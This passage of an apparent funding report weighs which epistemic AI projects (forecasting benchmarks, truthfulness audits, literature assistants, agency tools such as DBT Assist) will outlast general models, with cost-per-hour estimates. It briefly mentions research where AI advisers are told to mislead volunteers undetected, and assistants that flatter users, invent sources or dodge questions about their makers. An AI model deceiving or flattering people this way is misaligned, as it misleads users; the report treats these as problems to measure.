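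The older projects also controlled the most important part of what they offered. Wikipedia has its articles and editors, Signal wrote its protocol, and Mozilla makes its own browser engine. Let's Encrypt at first relied on IdenTrust to get its certificates trusted, but by August 2018 every major browser and operating system trusted them directly. A small AI project that rents a frontier model has little such control. An open-weight model gives it more, but the project still depends on someone else to pay for training the next one.

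An open standard works best when people agree on what it should do. No program can check a research summary for fairness the way a browser can immediately check whether a certificate is valid. The closest equivalent in fact-checking was the ClaimReview format. When Google stopped showing it, publishers still had the format but had lost most of its audience.

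## Choosing projects that general models will not replace

Let's Encrypt and Signal did work that lasted because other organisations could adopt it. A funder of epistemic AI can look for projects that others could adopt in the same way, but also has to guess what general models will be able to do by the time a grant ends.

In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden calls a project durable if more computing power won't solve the problem by default and companies don't already have strong reasons to solve it. The first criterion favors generating forecasting questions automatically over writing rules for how to read a medical trial, as Sutton's bitter lesson implies. Under the second, he would leave long tasks and web browsing to the companies, which have huge incentives to improve both.

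He especially likes experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth. For example, researchers could give volunteers a forecasting question and an AI adviser, tell half the advisers to help and half to mislead without getting caught, and compare the forecasts. Such experiments are urgent in a way that most AI research isn't, because volunteers have to make their forecasts before they learn what happened. Researchers can test a model on old events years later if its training data ends early enough.

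Forethought has since extended this to other work that happens at human speed. If a charity wants to automate a kind of research, it could start recording researchers' discussions now and use the recordings as training data later. Forethought also prefers curating good data sets to improving scaffolds for particular models, because the data will probably still be useful when the models change.

80,000 Hours advises people to look for gaps in the market and to choose work that is unlikely to speed up dangerous AI abilities and is more useful for good purposes than for bad ones. By that standard, a fact-checker is a safer choice than a tool for strategic planning.

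Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, predicts in its *Request for Proposals* that AI companies will stop their research assistants from inventing papers and court cases, because they have a commercial reason to avoid glaring errors. It expects subtler errors to last if they don't hurt sales. Flattery is an example, since people often like an assistant that agrees with them.

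A funder can therefore ask whether a paying customer would notice the fault. A customer who clicks on a reference will notice if the paper doesn't exist, but she probably won't notice if the assistant slightly favours studies she already agreed with.

These criteria don't favour Elicit's original market. Finnveden thinks automating highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining medical trials, is too narrow, because software could do it perfectly and still add little to strategic thinking.

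### Where the advice conflicts

Finnveden wants some epistemic work to happen inside frontier developers, partly because outside tools may one day fall too far behind to be useful. But he also wants independent evaluators to publish how often assistants make false statements or tell different audiences contradictory things. An employee is badly placed to do that. If she found, for example, that her company's assistant was more evasive about the company's own lawsuits than about a rival's, her managers could decide whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

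Campbell Brown, who runs an auditing startup called Forum AI, makes the same complaint in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, saying the companies are "essentially grading their own homework."

It seems best for people who build tools to work inside the companies and for people who evaluate the tools to work outside. Outside evaluators will get later and more limited access to new models, but readers will have more reason to believe them. Finnveden also suggests building outside a company while consulting its staff about what they need. That works for a forecasting tool, but an auditor who hopes the company will adopt her product has a reason to soften her criticism.

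Another problem with the advice to look for gaps is that a gap may exist because nobody wants the product. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forum post by someone who was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that this is true of forecasting. He estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it, and he sees little evidence that this has led to better decisions. He argues that if forecasts were really useful, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to new platforms.

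The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in the comments that its research had informed some very important decisions, but that most of the details were confidential. The post and the reply could both be right. A funder who has seen the confidential cases may have good reason to continue, but nobody else can check the institute's claim. Another commenter asked how much time leaders of charities outside AI had spent thinking of forecasts they could use. If they have spent none, low demand may only mean that nobody has asked them properly.

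Coefficient Giving's request for proposals promised about $8 million to $10 million in grants. It closed to applications in February 2026, and later that month Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would fund fewer projects than planned. On 30 March it closed its Forecasting Fund, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. It seems more likely to have raised its standards for forecasting grants than to have decided that forecasting is useless.

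Charging for a product doesn't reliably show whether people don't want it or can't pay for it. A funder could instead ask potential users for another scarce resource, such as staff time. A ministry with no software budget may still be able to lend an analyst for one afternoon a week. If it won't lend one to work with a free tool, it probably doesn't want the tool.

### What to ask before paying

An applicant can check with little effort whether a general assistant can already do the job from a plain prompt. The applicant collects 50 real tasks from likely users and gives each one to the tool and to the best available assistant, which gets the same files and a paragraph of instructions. The users then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Repeating the test with a year-old model shows how fast the gap is closing. If the tool won 30 more tasks than it lost against the older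 model but only 15 more against the newer one, its lead halved in a year. At that rate, the lead would be about four tasks by the end of a two-year grant.

The British government's own AI tools illustrate the risk of being replaced by general models. In January 2025 it launched Humphrey, a suite of AI tools for public services that included Redbox, an assistant for summarising policy and preparing briefings. Redbox had thousands of government users at its peak, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the government has since closed Redbox and three other tools. The minister responsible said that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms." This probably applies to Redbox, since any general assistant can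 summarise a document.

The government kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, and Extract, which digitises old planning documents. It says it chose them for their impact on the public, so keeping them doesn't prove that a general assistant couldn't do the same work.

One version of Redbox also survived. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took the open-source code in 2024 and was running it within a month. According to DBT, staff could use public AI models but couldn't give them classified information, which left a use for an internal tool. The department then spent two years changing it. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the team moved from a blank chat box towards separate tools for particular jobs. Submissions Checker looks for weak arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, and InvestLens finds information about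 companies in internal databases. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* still describes the suite as current, although the department has changed its name.

In the plain-prompt test, a good page of instructions might reproduce much of Submissions Checker in any assistant that the department allows to read sensitive papers. InvestLens should be harder to replace because a general assistant can't search the department's databases until somebody connects it to them.

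A funder should also find out who else is building the same thing, and even the recommended niches can fill up. Independent evaluation of assistants is a favourite of Finnveden, Forethought and Coefficient Giving, but it now has several entrants:

| Audit | What the auditors did |
|---|---|
| European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC, 2025 | 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged four assistants' answers about the news, in 14 languages |
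| Forum AI, May 2026 | Asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and graded the answers with its own AI model |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Asks several chatbots about a claim before and after publishing a fact-check of it |

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the details of the broadcasters' audit, and *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives those of the propaganda test. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits of subtler faults, in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that could support conspiracy theories.

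These audits can give very different impressions. Forum AI found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while chatbots looked better than search engines in the NPR test. The results are compatible, because nearly 36% of Forum AI's election answers contained a factual error and the other failures were about bias or sources. But a school choosing an assistant would struggle to combine the two. A new audit would therefore add more by repeating the same well-explained test every few months than by producing another alarming percentage. The EBU was looking for a way to continue its research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025).

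Full Fact tests chatbots with a method that other auditors would find hard to copy. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters ask ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim. They ask again after publication to see whether the answers have improved. Only an organisation that investigates new claims can ask these questions before the answer is online. In the first five months, the reporters recorded 39 major errors, and some chatbots later gave corrected answers, often citing Full Fact's article. The count doesn't show how often chatbots make errors, and Full Fact chooses claims that need checking, so an ordinary user would presumably see fewer errors.

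Choosing a project also means considering what would remain if the product failed. Redbox left open-source code that another department used for two years. ForecastBench would leave its questions and every system's past forecasts. A chat interface built on another company's model might leave nothing useful. A funder can make it more likely that something useful remains by holding back the last tenth of a grant until the project has published its data, its tests and an honest account of what went wrong.

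An applicant should also be able to name users and explain why they would trust the tool. Coefficient Giving's request asked for experience with important decision-makers or evidence that those decision-makers wanted the project. At DBT, an official who uses an AI summary in a paper for ministers has her own name on it, so the tool cites the exact page behind each claim. Those citations are a better reason for trust than the builder's good intentions. A tool that judges public disputes also needs to be open to audit, as Forethought recommends, so that people who disagree about the tool can examine it.

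Finally, the funder and the project should agree in advance when to stop. They might decide to close the tool if a plain prompt matches it in two tests in a row, or if fewer than half of its named users still open it after six months. Such a rule is much easier to write before anyone's job depends on the outcome. According to the forum post, forecasting may keep getting money because it has become part of the movement's culture, and a stopping rule would help guard against that. Closing a tool can also be a good result. When the British government ended its pilots, it moved the teams to problems in areas such as housing and education.

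### Four projects on one scale

The formula from the start of the report can compare different kinds of projects, though its results depend on the accuracy of the guesses used as inputs. The four candidates here are a general literature assistant like Elicit's 2025 version, a forecasting benchmark like ForecastBench, an audit like Full Fact's, and a single-agency tool like DBT Assist. Each gets $1 million over two years, which is the top of the range Coefficient Giving expected to pay for a typical project and roughly two years of Full Fact's £400,000 annual grant.

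The literature assistant and the agency tool help their own users directly, so

hours saved = users × hours saved per user each month at first × 1.44 × half-life in months × share of users with no equal alternative

| Input | Literature assistant | Tool for one agency |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000–20,000 | 500–2,000 |
| Hours saved per user each month, at first | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 |
| Half-life of the advantage | 3–12 months | 6–24 months |
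| Share with no equal alternative | 10–40% | 25–100% |

The user numbers for the literature assistant are guesses around the 10,000 in the earlier example. The range for the agency tool assumes that one department would have a fraction of the thousands of users Redbox had across government.

Elicit's testers thought it would save 4 to 10 hours more per review than its rivals, or about 0.3 to 1.7 hours a month for someone who does one or two reviews a year. DBT has published praise from a policy adviser but no measurement of time saved, so the estimate for the agency tool uses the same range. Both tools have longer half-lives than the two to six months for programming scaffolds because paper searches, internal databases and security rules should change more slowly than coding models. Most people who want a literature assistant can already choose among several good ones. Officials may have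 no approved alternative, although DBT had also planned a trial of Microsoft's Copilot.

The benchmark and the audit mostly help people who never see them, by causing a developer to improve a general assistant sooner:

hours gained = chance that a developer responds × months sooner × people who benefit × hours gained per person each month

| Input | Forecasting benchmark | Truthfulness audit |
|---|---|---|
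| Chance that a developer responds | 1–25% | 1–25% |
| Months sooner | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| People who benefit | 1–4 million | 10–40 million |
| Minutes gained per person each month | 0.5–2 | 0.25–1 |

The chance of a response is the weakest estimate here. According to the EBU, the share of answers to the BBC with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the first audit and the second. Assistants can improve quickly, then, but newer models might have produced the whole improvement without an audit. The range is one to four months because developers release models every few months, and a fix that misses one release could arrive with the next.

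The numbers of people are guesses. Few people use chatbots for news yet, according to The Straits Times, but a few per cent of the largest assistants' users would still be tens of millions. Far fewer probably ask for forecasts. If each avoided error is worth ten minutes, someone who asks five factual questions a month gains half a minute each month when the assistant becomes one percentage point more accurate. A better forecast could matter more to the person who asked for it, so the benchmark's range is twice as high.

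The middle results below use the geometric mean of each range, such as 10,000 users for 5,000 to 20,000. The low and high results assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely.

| Project | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature assistant | 1,100 hours | 17,300 hours | 277,000 hours |
| Truthfulness audit | 400 hours | 16,700 hours | 667,000 hours |
| Tool for one agency | 500 hours | 8,700 hours | 139,000 hours |
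| Forecasting benchmark | 80 hours | 3,300 hours | 133,000 hours |

The literature assistant and the audit are practically tied, and which is better depends on the chance that a developer responds to the audit. At 25%, the audit gains 83,000 hours, far more than anything else in the middle column. At 1%, it gains 3,300 and falls behind the agency tool. Changing this chance can multiply or divide the middle result by five, while changing any other input can at most double or halve it. A funder would therefore learn more from a few conversations with developers than from a better estimate of the literature assistant's number of users. It could ask them which team would receive the audit's results and what that team did about the last audit.

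In the earlier example, $1 million had to buy 100,000 hours to match a funder's other options. None of the middle results here reaches that threshold. The invented research tool did, but only because it saved each user four hours a month, twice the highest figure used here. At this price, a funder with good alternatives should probably reject an average project of any of the four kinds and wait for one with unusually strong evidence or a much lower budget.

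ForecastBench may have started as a cheap project. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* records a $100,000 grant for such a benchmark. At that price, the project has to produce only 10,000 hours, which it would do if the chance of a response were 15%. The full cost is surely higher but hard to separate from the cost of the institute's other work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) gives the institute $10.08 million over three years for all its work.

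The benchmark also looks weak partly because accuracy benchmarks already exist. Coefficient Giving wanted a strong case for any new one, but was interested in tests of whether AI forecasts are relevant to a decision. Such a benchmark might be more likely to change what developers do, because few others measure this.

All these results weight every hour equally. If an hour of an official's work matters twice as much as an ordinary hour, the agency tool matches the literature assistant. If it matters 12 times as much, the tool passes 100,000 hours. Twelve seems too high for a trade department looking up company records, but might be reasonable for a small office deciding whether a dangerous AI model is safe to release. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophes should therefore choose the agency before choosing the software.

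### When a short life is good enough

A short-lived tool can be worth buying if it costs little to build. If the literature assistant's advantage has a half-life of only three months and the other inputs stay at their middle values, it saves about 8,700 hours. That is far too little to justify spending $1 million. But if two people can build it for $50,000, it needs to save only 5,000 hours to be a good purchase. Such small budgets can be realistic, since Jeffrey Liang's forecasting system cost far less than $50,000.

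A tool that will soon be obsolete can also be worth building if it is ready when it's needed. For example, a government without anything like Consult might receive 40,000 responses to an eight-week consultation on an AI law. A $50,000 tool would save officials five minutes per response, or about 3,300 hours in total. General assistants would do the job equally well six months later, but by then the officials would have finished reading and the draft law would be in parliament. The hours saved wouldn't justify the tool if this work were valued like normal office work, but they would if getting this law right mattered at least twice as much.

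Another reason to prefer short projects, according to Forethought, is that people can predict the near future better than the distant future. A funder who wants to know whether assistants will catch up within eight weeks can test the current ones and ask about planned releases. For a three-year project, the funder has to guess about models that nobody has started training.

A charity that builds a short-lived tool should plan to close it. It can hire contractors instead of founding an organisation, tell users the closing date on the first day, and let them download their work in a format that a general assistant can read. Otherwise it may spend the second year raising money to maintain a tool that its users no longer need.
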